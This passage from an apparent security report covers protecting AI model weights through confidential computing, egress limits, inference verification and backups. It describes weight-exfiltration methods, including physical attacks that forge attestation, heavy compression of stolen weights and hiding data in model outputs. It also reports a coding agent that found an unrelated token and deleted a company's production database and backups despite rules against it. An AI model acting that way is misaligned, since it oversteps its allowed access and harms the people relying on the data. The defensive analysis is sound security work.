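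4. The key service compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If they match, it sends the data key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. Fortanix's *Secure Key Release* describes the principle: the service gives out keys only after certain security checks.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again with a temporary key for the trip to the GPU. They pass through a "bounce buffer", a piece of ordinary memory that both sides can reach, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.
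6. If several GPUs share the work, they encrypt what they send each other over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips.

Step 4 makes this more secure than ordinary encrypted storage, because a thief with a stolen password would also have to run approved software on approved hardware to get the data key. The cloud provider's administrators can start and stop the virtual machine, but they cannot look inside it.

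Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the weights in their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the Hopper H100 leaves its memory and NVLink traffic unencrypted, and that Blackwell's B100 encrypts both. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that both generations restrict access to GPU memory but leave its contents unencrypted, because decrypting them at every read would be too slow. The earlier study could not obtain a B100 in protected mode, while Jain and colleagues were arguing for their own product, which fills the gap. Until experiments settle the question, owners would do well to assume that GPU memory is unencrypted.

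### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight Blackwell B200 chips. They ran each job with the protection on and off, using the same machine and disks. They restarted the machine before each measurement because leftovers from an earlier test had once made a 2 percent slowdown look like 16 percent.

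| Job | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Serving on one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four chips, tuned | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight chips, tuned | About 3% |
| Serving on one chip, software as shipped | 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Nearly all of the slowdown comes from communication, since the chips do their arithmetic at full speed. Sending an instruction from the processor to the GPU takes 15.7 microseconds with protection on, up from 3.5. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small test program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 instructions per step. With protection on, a step took 6.4 milliseconds instead of 2.6. When they bundled the 181 instructions into one, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. The extra 12 microseconds per instruction account for only about 2.2 of the 3.7 additional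 milliseconds, and Asad and Grunseid call the figure a lower bound.

Training is harder to speed up in this way. The chips constantly exchange intermediate results and have to encrypt every byte. If the cost of a run is proportional to the time it takes, a 10–13 percent loss would add roughly $10–15 million to a run that otherwise costs $100 million. But the measurement covers eight chips in one machine, and large training runs use many thousands.

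Other studies found larger losses in serving. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) confirms that the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed, but the same serving program, vLLM, lost about 10 percent on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26 percent on the much faster B300. Data moving between the protected virtual machine and the GPU have to queue on a single path. A faster chip spends a larger share of its time waiting for them, so the penalty for untuned software may well keep growing as chips get faster. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly stable loss, but the larger of its two models reached its limit at fewer simultaneous requests than without protection.

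Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, and their best results depend on patched software. Still, they published the bad results and traced them to particular settings. A developer with good engineers can probably serve a model with a performance loss of a few percent, but a customer who installs standard software and switches protection on should expect a much larger loss.

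Loading the weights also takes longer, because the encrypted path carries only about 10 gigabytes per second to each chip. Eight chips could load a terabyte in about 13 seconds if all the paths ran at full speed. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation and starting the virtual machine take. Protection also disables much of the software that engineers use to find slow code, because it could leak the contents of protected memory. Losing that software may bother a research team more than a 3 percent loss of speed.

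RAND includes confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark. Its experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider it ready for production. The speed measurements suggest that performance is no longer a good reason to avoid it, at least for serving models. NIST, the American standards agency, has since drafted a report on using it for AI in the cloud.

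### Where the protection breaks

Attestation proves which program is running but doesn't prove that the program is safe. If the approved serving software has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, it will pass every check and still leak the weights. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker might extract data by combining operations that are harmless individually. They say current products have no defence against this. To prevent it, the chip could accept operations only in an approved order, or accept only larger, pre-checked blocks of operations.

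Nvidia's protection also depends on the main processor and, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) notes, cannot operate on its own. Thiergart and colleagues say that on Blackwell both memory isolation and the checking of code rely on the processor's protected mode. A flaw in Intel's or AMD's product can therefore expose weights on an Nvidia chip. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) warns that known weaknesses could lead to breaches on the H100. The SL5 draft asks for chips that can refuse the processor access to their memory, whatever software the processor is running. Researchers have published such a design, Ascend-CC, but hardware features take years to develop, and the draft lists as an open question whether they will be available in time. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the existing protection is because, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap,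 and Bridge* says, Nvidia discloses too little about it.

Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Thiergart and colleagues observe that commercial threat models, which list the attacks a vendor's product should withstand, leave out physical ones. Asad and Grunseid say the technology keeps out people with physical access, but they measured only speed and assumed the technology was secure.

Jain and colleagues describe an earlier attack named Hermes, in which a device on the connection between processor and GPU recorded the traffic and reconstructed a neural network without any loss. That connection was unencrypted, and confidential computing would have defeated the attack. In 2025, however, academic teams attacked protected processors by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. The memory encryption turned the same data at the same address into the same scrambled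 text every time, and researchers used these repetitions to work out secret keys, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. With one of those signing keys, an attacker can forge a report for a machine that has no protection, and the owner's key service will send that machine the data key.

The risk of physical tampering depends on who controls the data centre. In a developer's own guarded data centre, an attacker would need an accomplice on the staff. In a rented one, the provider's technicians handle the hardware every day, and confidential computing is supposed to keep the data from them too. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection wherever a chip holds unencrypted data, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data when it detects an intrusion.

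According to Jain and colleagues, the protected area covers the connections inside a machine and the NVLink connections within a group of chips, but not the ordinary network between racks, and one unprotected machine in a cluster breaks the guarantee. The largest group they know of is Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which fills a single rack. Developers can encrypt the traffic between racks, but the performance studies above don't show how much this would slow a large training run.

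### Scrambling the memory layout

CloakLM is a program designed to make stolen memory useless to a thief, without requiring special hardware. Jain and colleagues start from the observation that serving software stores a model's layers in order and each layer's weights side by side, so a thief who copies the raw memory can tell where everything belongs.

CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over the GPU's memory in 2-megabyte pages. The serving software keeps a table of where each page went, so the model works as before. CloakLM can repeat the shuffle while the model runs. It also fills the connection to the processor with meaningless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

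Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on Nvidia L40S chips with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. They copied the GPU's memory and tried to reassemble the model by putting blocks in different orders until it gave a known correct answer. With the normal layout, they reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. They saw no measurable slowdown in normal use, though the meaningless traffic added about 9 seconds to loading the smallest model and 35 seconds to loading the largest.

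They also simulated the Hermes attack on a small image classifier in software, since they had no device to record real traffic. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of the stolen copy from about 90 percent to 50 percent, which is no better than random guessing.

These results show that the simplest way of reassembling a model fails. Sixty-four megabytes make 32 pages, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, too many to try. But an attacker who could tell whether one page follows another would need at most 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, and the tests don't rule out such a method. The extra traffic is an even weaker obstacle. It lengthened the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to a little over 8 minutes, a delay that would be unlikely to deter an attacker.

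Jain and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They aim to make theft harder, not to guarantee secrecy, and they assume that the computer running the model is trustworthy. An intruder who controls that computer can read the table and undo the shuffle. CloakLM cannot replace confidential computing, but it could be a low-overhead addition to it if GPU memory really is unencrypted.

### Losing the keys

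AES-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, so nobody can recover a lost one by trying them all. If the master key is lost, the data keys it encrypts are unreadable, and so are the weights. Extra copies of the encrypted weights don't help if they all depend on the same master key.

A company can lose a master key because the only hardware module holding it fails or because an administrator deletes the wrong entry. Some companies delete keys on purpose to quickly make every copy of an old file unreadable, including copies they can no longer find. An attacker with permission to delete keys could remotely destroy a model and its backups with one command. Amazon's key service therefore waits 30 days by default, and at least 7, before deleting a key, so that the owner has time to notice and cancel the deletion.

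The usual protection against losing an encryption key is a recovery route, such as a spare key in a safe. RAND's SL5 benchmark bars any such "key retrieval" system. The rule is sound because a recovery route is a second way in, and an intelligence agency will attack whichever way is weaker. RAND also gives security strong priority over availability at this level. In its example, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

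That priority makes sense in a report about theft, but the attackers at this level are states, and some may be content to deprive a rival of its model. Thiergart and colleagues include this motive in their threat model and name availability as one of their three aims, and their draft doesn't repeat RAND's rule. A master key that nobody can recover makes a saboteur's job easier, because he can destroy the few devices that hold the key instead of finding and deleting every backup.

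The owner can reduce the risk without creating a back door by keeping the master key in several identical modules at different sites, all under the same strict controls, or by splitting it among several holders. RAND's rule would allow this if "key retrieval" means a separate, easier way to get the key. Each additional module gives attackers another target, but it is harder to attack than another unencrypted copy of the weights. The owner should also encrypt the backups under a different master key, with different administrators, so that deleting one key cannot make both the working copies and the backups unreadable. RAND's rule is safest for working copies, which the owner can replace from a backup. If she also applies it to the last good backup, the model's survival depends on never losing a 32-byte key.

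## Limiting how much data can leave

Encryption no longer helps once an intruder controls a machine that has decrypted the weights, but the intruder still has to get them out of the building. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, points out that if nobody can carry out a drive, the only way out is the internet connection. The weights take up terabytes, while the answers that customers receive are mostly short text. An egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a system in a given time, uses this difference. The cap can be low enough that copying the weights takes months or years, yet high enough to let the answers through.

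In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt worked out the idea in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In its most ambitious version, the servers send out less data over the model's whole working life than the weights contain, so even an intruder with full control of the servers could not copy out all the weights. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out all theft except physical theft, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence.

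### How long a theft takes

The number of days an intruder needs to copy a model over the network is

T = M / (c × R).

M is the size of the weights, and R is the amount of data the intruder can get out per day. The compression factor c is the original size divided by the compressed size, so c is 16 if the intruder shrinks the file to a sixteenth of its size. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of this formula. It defines c as the fraction of the file that remains, such as 1/32, so it multiplies by c instead of dividing.

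If the owner has the same chance *p* of detecting the theft on each day, the intruder's chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the intruder can get out 1 gigabyte a day.

| Compression | Days needed | Chance of success if *p* = 1% | Chance of success if *p* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | About 2 in a billion | 14% |
| 16-fold | 125 | 28% | 88% |
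| 160-fold | 12.5 | 88% | 99% |

With a daily detection chance of 1 percent, 16-fold compression raises a theft's chance of success from almost zero to more than a quarter. With 0.1 percent, the value that Brown and colleagues assume, even the uncompressed theft succeeds about one time in seven. The owner therefore needs good monitoring as well as a low limit on outgoing data. Keeping the compressed theft, which takes 125 days, below a 1 percent chance of success would require a daily detection chance of about 3.6 percent.

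Nobody knows the real value of *p*, and it is unlikely to stay constant. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that heavier activity might make an intruder easier to detect, and that the owner might notice an intruder using her servers to compress the weights. They also assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. If so, detecting a theft on day 124 of 125 is nearly as good as detecting it on the first day, as long as the owner can cut the connection at once.

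### How low the limit can go

The owner cannot set the limit below the amount of data customers need. Greenblatt expected this amount to be small compared with the weights. He relied on Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb for spending a training budget efficiently, which gives a model one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. He argued that a developer whose best model generates far more text than it was trained on should have spent more on training a better one. The number of tokens a model generates in its lifetime should then be roughly comparable to its number of parameters.

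He gave the example of a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If software could compress the text to 0.1 bits per token, all the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

A more recent estimate is less encouraging. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guesses that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model takes up about 1 terabyte. Limiting outgoing data to the level of normal traffic would then delay a thief by only one day. Rinberg starts from a trillion tokens a day at OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, and counts 2 bytes per token. That makes 2 terabytes, but he gives 500 gigabytes. With this error corrected, his method gives 4 terabytes a day for OpenAI and a delay of six hours.

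A reader who commented on the post estimated that a data centre outputs 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that a model's weights take up 1 to 10 terabytes. These numbers are guesses from public figures, and a developer's traffic is spread over several models and sites, but they suggest that Greenblatt's lifetime limit is unrealistic for a popular model. Four terabytes of text a day is 2 trillion tokens, which would take up 25 gigabytes even at his optimistic 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a terabyte of weights could leave in 40 days.

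### Compressing the answers

Greenblatt proposed splitting the service between two data centres so that the limit could be lower. The inner one holds the weights and writes the answers, while the outer one deals with customers. Both have a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would matter little. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, so the inner data centre has to send only enough information to correct the predictions.

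This method is called arithmetic coding. A token to which the weaker model gave the probability *q* takes about −log₂ *q* bits. A token given a probability of 50 percent takes 1 bit, and one given 99 percent takes about 0.014 bits. Without predictions, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits. In an experiment that Fabien Roger ran for Greenblatt's post, small models got below 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt doubted that they could reach 0.1 bits without further measures.

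Rinberg reports that an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model compressed real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their original size. Add-on modules trained for particular subjects brought this down to 9 percent, which would turn a delay of one day into about 11 days. These methods reproduce the text exactly. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) also asked the model to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible. This reduced answers to mathematics and coding problems to about 3 percent of their original size, but customers would get a shorter text than the model first wrote.

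Their most extreme method sends only ten bits per problem. A small model, Claude Haiku, tries to solve a problem and then asks ten yes-or-no questions about its solution. A larger model, Claude Opus, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. The inner data centre can run its own copy of Haiku to work out the questions, so they don't need to cross the limited connection.

Of the problems that Opus could solve and Haiku initially could not, Haiku then solved 23 to 72 percent on the easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on the harder ones. However, the 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Haiku reached 67 percent on the same set by answering its own questions. On algebra, it did slightly better without Opus. Much of the improvement therefore came from giving Haiku a second look at its work, and customers would still have received many wrong answers. Rinberg says this method isn't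 ready for production.

Greenblatt suggests some simpler ways to reduce how much data leaves the inner data centre. Customers' questions can stay inside, as can rejected drafts and most of the model's intermediate reasoning. Researchers who need large amounts of output could work on computers next to the inner data centre that have their own limit on outgoing data.

### The dispute over rate limits

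RAND's experts disagreed about whether rate limits could stop a thief without harming the service. Whether they can depends on how much data a company sends and how much of that traffic an intruder can use. Demand comes in bursts, so a limit that never delays customers has to be well above average demand, which leaves spare capacity for an intruder to use. Demand also grows, and products that send pictures or speech need far more capacity than those that send text.

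An intruder who took over the whole connection would probably be noticed. When a reader of Rinberg's post asked whether somebody would notice if every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours, Rinberg agreed that this was likely, and replied that an intruder who can use only a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. He also pointed out that a limiter can allow short bursts while holding the daily total fixed. A limiter can be simple enough for engineers to check that it works, with fewer than 200 lines of code or just a cable that cannot carry more than the limit.

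Brown and colleagues' assumptions show how much depends on the product. They consider a 1.8-trillion-parameter model, whose weights take up 3.6 terabytes. At the top of their range, an intruder controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. Putting these values into their formula gives the following times:

| What an average user receives per day | Time to steal the uncompressed weights | Time after 32-fold compression |
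|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 6 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The sceptics' case looks weak for text, since a limit that customers hardly notice could still delay a thief by months, but a limit on the final output is almost useless for video. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, and putting a separate limit on the connection between them. An intruder on the language model's servers could then send out data only at the rate needed for text.

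### Anthropic's limits

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had put "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in place, which limit the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusually heavy traffic that signals a possible theft. Anthropic expects to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had otherwise compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to copy out the weights before being detected.

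The measure was one of more than 100 new security controls. Many of the others followed established practice elsewhere, but Anthropic called this one "a more unique, experimental control" in its full report. To set the limits, the company also had to find out which data were leaving its systems, and knowing this helped it detect and respond to attacks.

The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic's Risk Report listed them as a way to slow the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights". The attackers that the report says Anthropic's protections should stop do not include sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically target the company. None of these documents gives the actual limit. Keeping it secret may help against thieves, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how long a theft would take.

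### Compressing the stolen weights

Developers compress models to run them more cheaply, but they usually stop at about a quarter of the original size because the compressed model still has to work quickly and well. A thief can compress a model further, accepting serious damage and repairing it later. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller a thief could make a model this way.

They divided the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a list of typical patterns. The compressed file then mostly contains references to the list. After decompressing it, they trained the model further to repair the damage. They tested this on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have about 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Guessing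 gives a score of about 25. The compression factors assume an original size of 16 bits per parameter.

| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression | Original score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 7.9-fold | 56.5 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 13.9-fold | 56.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 27.6-fold | 56.5 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5.3-fold | 70.5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7.1-fold | 70.5 | 61.2 |
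| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 10.5-fold | 70.5 | 48.5 |

The second row is the paper's main result. Brown and colleagues call it 16-fold compression, though 16 bits divided by 1.15 is closer to 14. The model lost only 1.6 points on the exam. The repair used 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training text. Training random weights by the same amount left the score at 25.6, so the model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

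The damage was larger on ordinary text, where the repaired model gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) about a third lower than the original did. The bigger model also did much worse, losing 22 points at 10.5-fold compression. Its repair training used only 50 million tokens, so more might have helped, but the evidence that 16-fold compression is nearly harmless comes from one small model.

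Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, and give factors of up to 100 in their abstract. For Llama-3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, the decompressed parameters stayed close to the originals even at 0.1 bits per parameter. This 160-fold compression would shrink a 140-gigabyte file to less than 1 gigabyte. But Brown and colleagues lacked the resources to fully evaluate the model, and it may not work even if the errors in its parameters are small. An earlier version of the work, Brown and Mazeika's *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, claimed only up to 16-fold compression.

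Owners should probably plan for a compression factor of about 16 and treat 100 as an unproven possibility. They also need to be consistent about the starting size. If the owner stores the weights at 4 bits per number, a thief who compresses them to 1 bit per number shrinks the file only fourfold.

### Checking the answers

An intruder who controls a serving system could try to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to customers, which is a form of steganography. Karvonen proposes filtering the outgoing text with a second language model, flagging messages that are unusually hard for that model to predict. A careful intruder can get past this filter by producing natural-looking text.

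Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose a stricter check. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software then picks one with the help of a pseudo-random number. This number comes from a seed, so another computer with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the choice. The check works as follows:

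1. The serving system writes an answer.
2. A separate server, with its own hardware and software, takes the prompt, the answer and the seed, and runs the model on them. Because the answer already exists, it can process all the tokens together, typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing them.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest system with this seed would have been to choose it.
4. It flags answers that deviate too far from what an honest system would have written.

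Uncompromised systems also sometimes produce different results, because different chips and programs round numbers slightly differently. The check has to allow for these small differences, so an intruder can hide some information in them. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that the check left less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information usable to an intruder, which makes theft at least 200 times slower.

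They illustrate this with a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic per day, for which the time rises from about one day to more than 200. Gb normally means gigabits, and at 1,000 gigabits a day, a terabyte would take eight days to transfer. The one-day figure is correct only if they mean gigabytes.

The rate of false alarms is less clear, because it is below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (one in 10,000) in the list of contributions. Among a million honest items, the first rate would produce up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could investigate 100 alarms by hand, but 10,000 would require an automatic response that might interrupt service to innocent customers.

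Compression would also weaken the protection. A thief who first shrank the weights 16-fold would need 12.5 days to steal them instead of 200, though without the check the same thief would need only an hour and a half. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, which creates another target, but it is easier to isolate because it never has to communicate with customers. The check can also reveal ordinary software faults. It does not cover a model whose intended behaviour includes revealing its own weights.

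Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the company had built a prototype that runs on its live service and checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. The company had also started digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which had caught one harmless fault. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the purpose is to detect whether attackers have secretly changed a model.

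Anthropic's system protects integrity, and it isn't clear how far it also limits theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues warn that some existing checks show only that a text is consistent with the model's calculations, not that the model chose each token. The system would have to check those choices too in order to limit hidden data.

### Changing and marking the weights

Greenblatt also suggested regularly changing the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers. A thief who copies the model piece by piece would then end up with pieces that don't fit together. For example, part of a language model uses two tables of numbers, A and B, only through their product AᵀB. For any invertible table O, the owner can replace A with (O⁻¹)ᵀA and B with OB. The product stays the same because O⁻¹O cancels out, but every number in the two tables may change.

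Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could undo this for a single layer with little effort. Restoring a whole model seemed much harder, so the defense may still slow a thief down. They also trained a model to make its weights less regular and therefore harder to compress. This would lengthen a 125-day theft by only 3 to 10 percent, or about 4 to 13 days.

They consider forensic watermarks the most attractive of their defences. A watermark is a hidden label in the weights that identifies a copy. Theirs holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where the owner made the copy. They spread the label across one layer by slightly changing many of its weights, and add an error-correcting code so that the owner can still read the label if some bits are damaged. Adding the watermark took 0.1 seconds on a single chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw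 bits were wrong, and the code recovered the full label.

However, Brown and colleagues did not test whether a thief could remove the watermark deliberately. The training in their test was also about 800 times shorter than the repair they gave the smaller compressed model, so the watermark may not survive the kind of theft they describe. Even a perfect watermark doesn't prevent theft, but it can help the owner trace a leak and take the thief to court if the owner can obtain the stolen weights. This may work if someone publishes the weights or sells them openly, but the owner will probably never obtain them if an intelligence agency runs the model in secret.

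### What the limits miss

A network limit can't stop someone from walking out with a drive. Greenblatt imagines a data centre with thick walls and a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves and staff work in groups that watch one another. Several independent devices would measure the data leaving over the cables, so that a flaw in one could not hide a theft. He admits that attackers might still drill through a wall or smuggle out storage that a metal detector misses, but thinks that forcing them to do so would be a big improvement.

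The limit also has to cover every connection. Besides customer traffic, a data centre has links for administrators, activity logs and backups, and an intruder will look for the fastest one. If the main connection lets an intruder take 1 gigabyte a day but a forgotten one allows 100, the 2-terabyte model could be stolen in about 20 days instead of 2,000. In its 2025 report, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions to and bypasses of its security controls among its remaining tasks. Cutting the network connection would be safer, but in May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it planned to run some of its serving systems in isolated environments soon, though its prototypes had not focused on the physical security such a system needs.

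Traffic between training sites is harder to limit. If a developer trains one model in two data centres, the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data, and a limit low enough to hinder theft would stop the training. Sending a single 14-terabyte checkpoint between the sites each day would use 14,000 times what a 1-gigabyte daily limit allows. The developer can instead encrypt the link, treat both sites as one protected area and limit what leaves that area, but an intruder then needs to find an unguarded exit at only one site.

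Even a strict limit on outgoing data does not prevent the theft of small files. Companies often adapt a model with a small add-on file, and Rinberg calculates that a 100-megabyte file of this kind could be sent out in 2.4 hours over a connection limited to 1 gigabyte a day. Such a limit also cannot stop distillation, the theft of a few valuable lines of code, or an intruder from using the model where it is.

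Egress limits also don't prevent anyone from deleting the weights, and they can make it harder to keep off-site backups. At a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 38 years to reach a backup site. The owner needs a separate route for backups, such as encrypted drives that two employees transport together, and has to guard that route as carefully as the network.

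## Immutable and offline copies

Permissions and approvals make wrongful deletion less likely but cannot rule it out, so the owner also needs a copy that the same accident or attacker could not reach.

### Causes of loss

People and the programs acting for them sometimes delete files by mistake. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent (the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test environment when it came across credentials that did not match. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups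 attached to the volume. The newest backup Crane could still restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

Railway confirmed much of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Deletions through Railway's website took effect after 48 hours, but the agent's command took effect at once. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to these commands and to the deletion of backups. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so such a delay would have saved his database.

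The two accounts differ on what happened to the backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable, and adds that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but he doesn't say which copy the recovery came from. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. A language model will write a plausible explanation for almost anything on request, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume. The agent's instructions did contain rules against destructive commands, but those rules didn't prevent the deletion.

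A faulty backup program caused a much larger loss at Kyoto University. The university's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) puts the loss at about 77 terabytes, or 34 million files, belonging to 14 research groups. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the system, had revised the program's script for deleting log files older than ten days. In a letter translated by The Stack, HPE explained that it had overwritten the old script with the new one while the old one was still running. The computer switched to the new version partway through, where some variables had no value, and deleted the researchers' files instead of the logs. Deletions continued for 43 hours. The program needed only read permission to back up those files, and with that permission alone, the same bug could not have deleted them.

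Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. They often look for backups first, because a victim who can restore everything has little reason to pay.

Insiders can do similar damage out of anger. On 18 February 2025, a dismissed employee of Opexus, an American government contractor, deleted databases of public-records requests. Opexus restored them from a backup made on 14 February, but everything entered after that was lost, according to the US National Archives and Records Administration. The system's audit logs had also disappeared, so logs need protected copies as much as the data do.

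Sabotage can also corrupt files without deleting them. In August 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model (BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*). It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, alleging that he had manipulated code and made unauthorised changes (The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*, 2024). Social media posts had put the damage at up to $10 million, but ByteDance called the rumoured losses "seriously exaggerated" and said its large models were unaffected (Rogelberg, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, 2024). No verdict appears to be public, so these remain accusations. If a saboteur tampers with a training run, every checkpoint saved afterwards may contain the damage,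 and the owner has to go back to one from before the tampering began.

Fire destroys originals and any copies in the same room. On 26 September 2025, workers at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon were moving lithium-ion batteries to the basement, to separate them from the servers, when one sparked. The fire burnt out a server room and all 709 government systems in the centre stopped, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), a paper by the country's national AI strategy committee. Full recovery took 95 days.

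The destroyed systems included G-Drive, where 125,000 officials stored 858 terabytes of working documents. An official quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* said that G-Drive, unlike other systems, had no backup because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage". The ministry judged it completely lost, though it believed that final reports survived in another system. Data from a lawmaker's office, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, indicate that none of the 96 destroyed systems had disaster recovery, which usually means a second site ready to take over. AI developers may be tempted to leave training data without a backup for similar reasons, since it is also bulky and seldom urgent.

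Files can also become corrupted without anyone tampering with them. A disk may return a wrong bit, or a defective chip may get a calculation wrong, without reporting an error. While training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed six to silent corruption of this kind, not counting any it did not detect.

### Why replication is not backup

Replication keeps a second copy of the data up to date with the first. If a disk or a whole storage server fails, the owner can switch to the other copy and lose little or no data. But the replication software also repeats deletions on the second copy, and it copies files that ransomware has encrypted or a faulty disk has corrupted. The faster the replication, the less time the owner has to stop these changes from reaching the second copy.

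Kyoto's backup system periodically synchronised the main storage with a second storage area and deleted from the second whatever had disappeared from the first, according to Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems*. The university could still restore the files of ten of the 14 groups. About 28 of the 77 terabytes had no backup, and about 8 terabytes of actual research data were permanently lost (RCR Wireless' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research*).

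After the incident, the university changed the program to keep one old generation of deleted files for about a week, if space allows. It also advised researchers to copy important files to another system. A week is long enough to recover files if somebody notices the loss in two days, but too short for a damaged checkpoint that nobody opens for a month. Owners should therefore keep some old versions for longer than they expect a fault to stay hidden.

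### Copies that resist deletion

An immutable copy is one that nobody, except possibly a few administrators, can change or delete before a set date. Products sold under this label differ greatly in which administrators, if any, can override that restriction.

On Linux, an administrator can set an immutable flag on a file. The kernel then blocks all users, even root, from changing, renaming or deleting it. The flag is a good defence against a faulty script, which would get an error and leave the file intact. But an attacker with root access can clear the flag with a single command, or bypass the file system and wipe the disk directly, so the flag delays them by only a few seconds.

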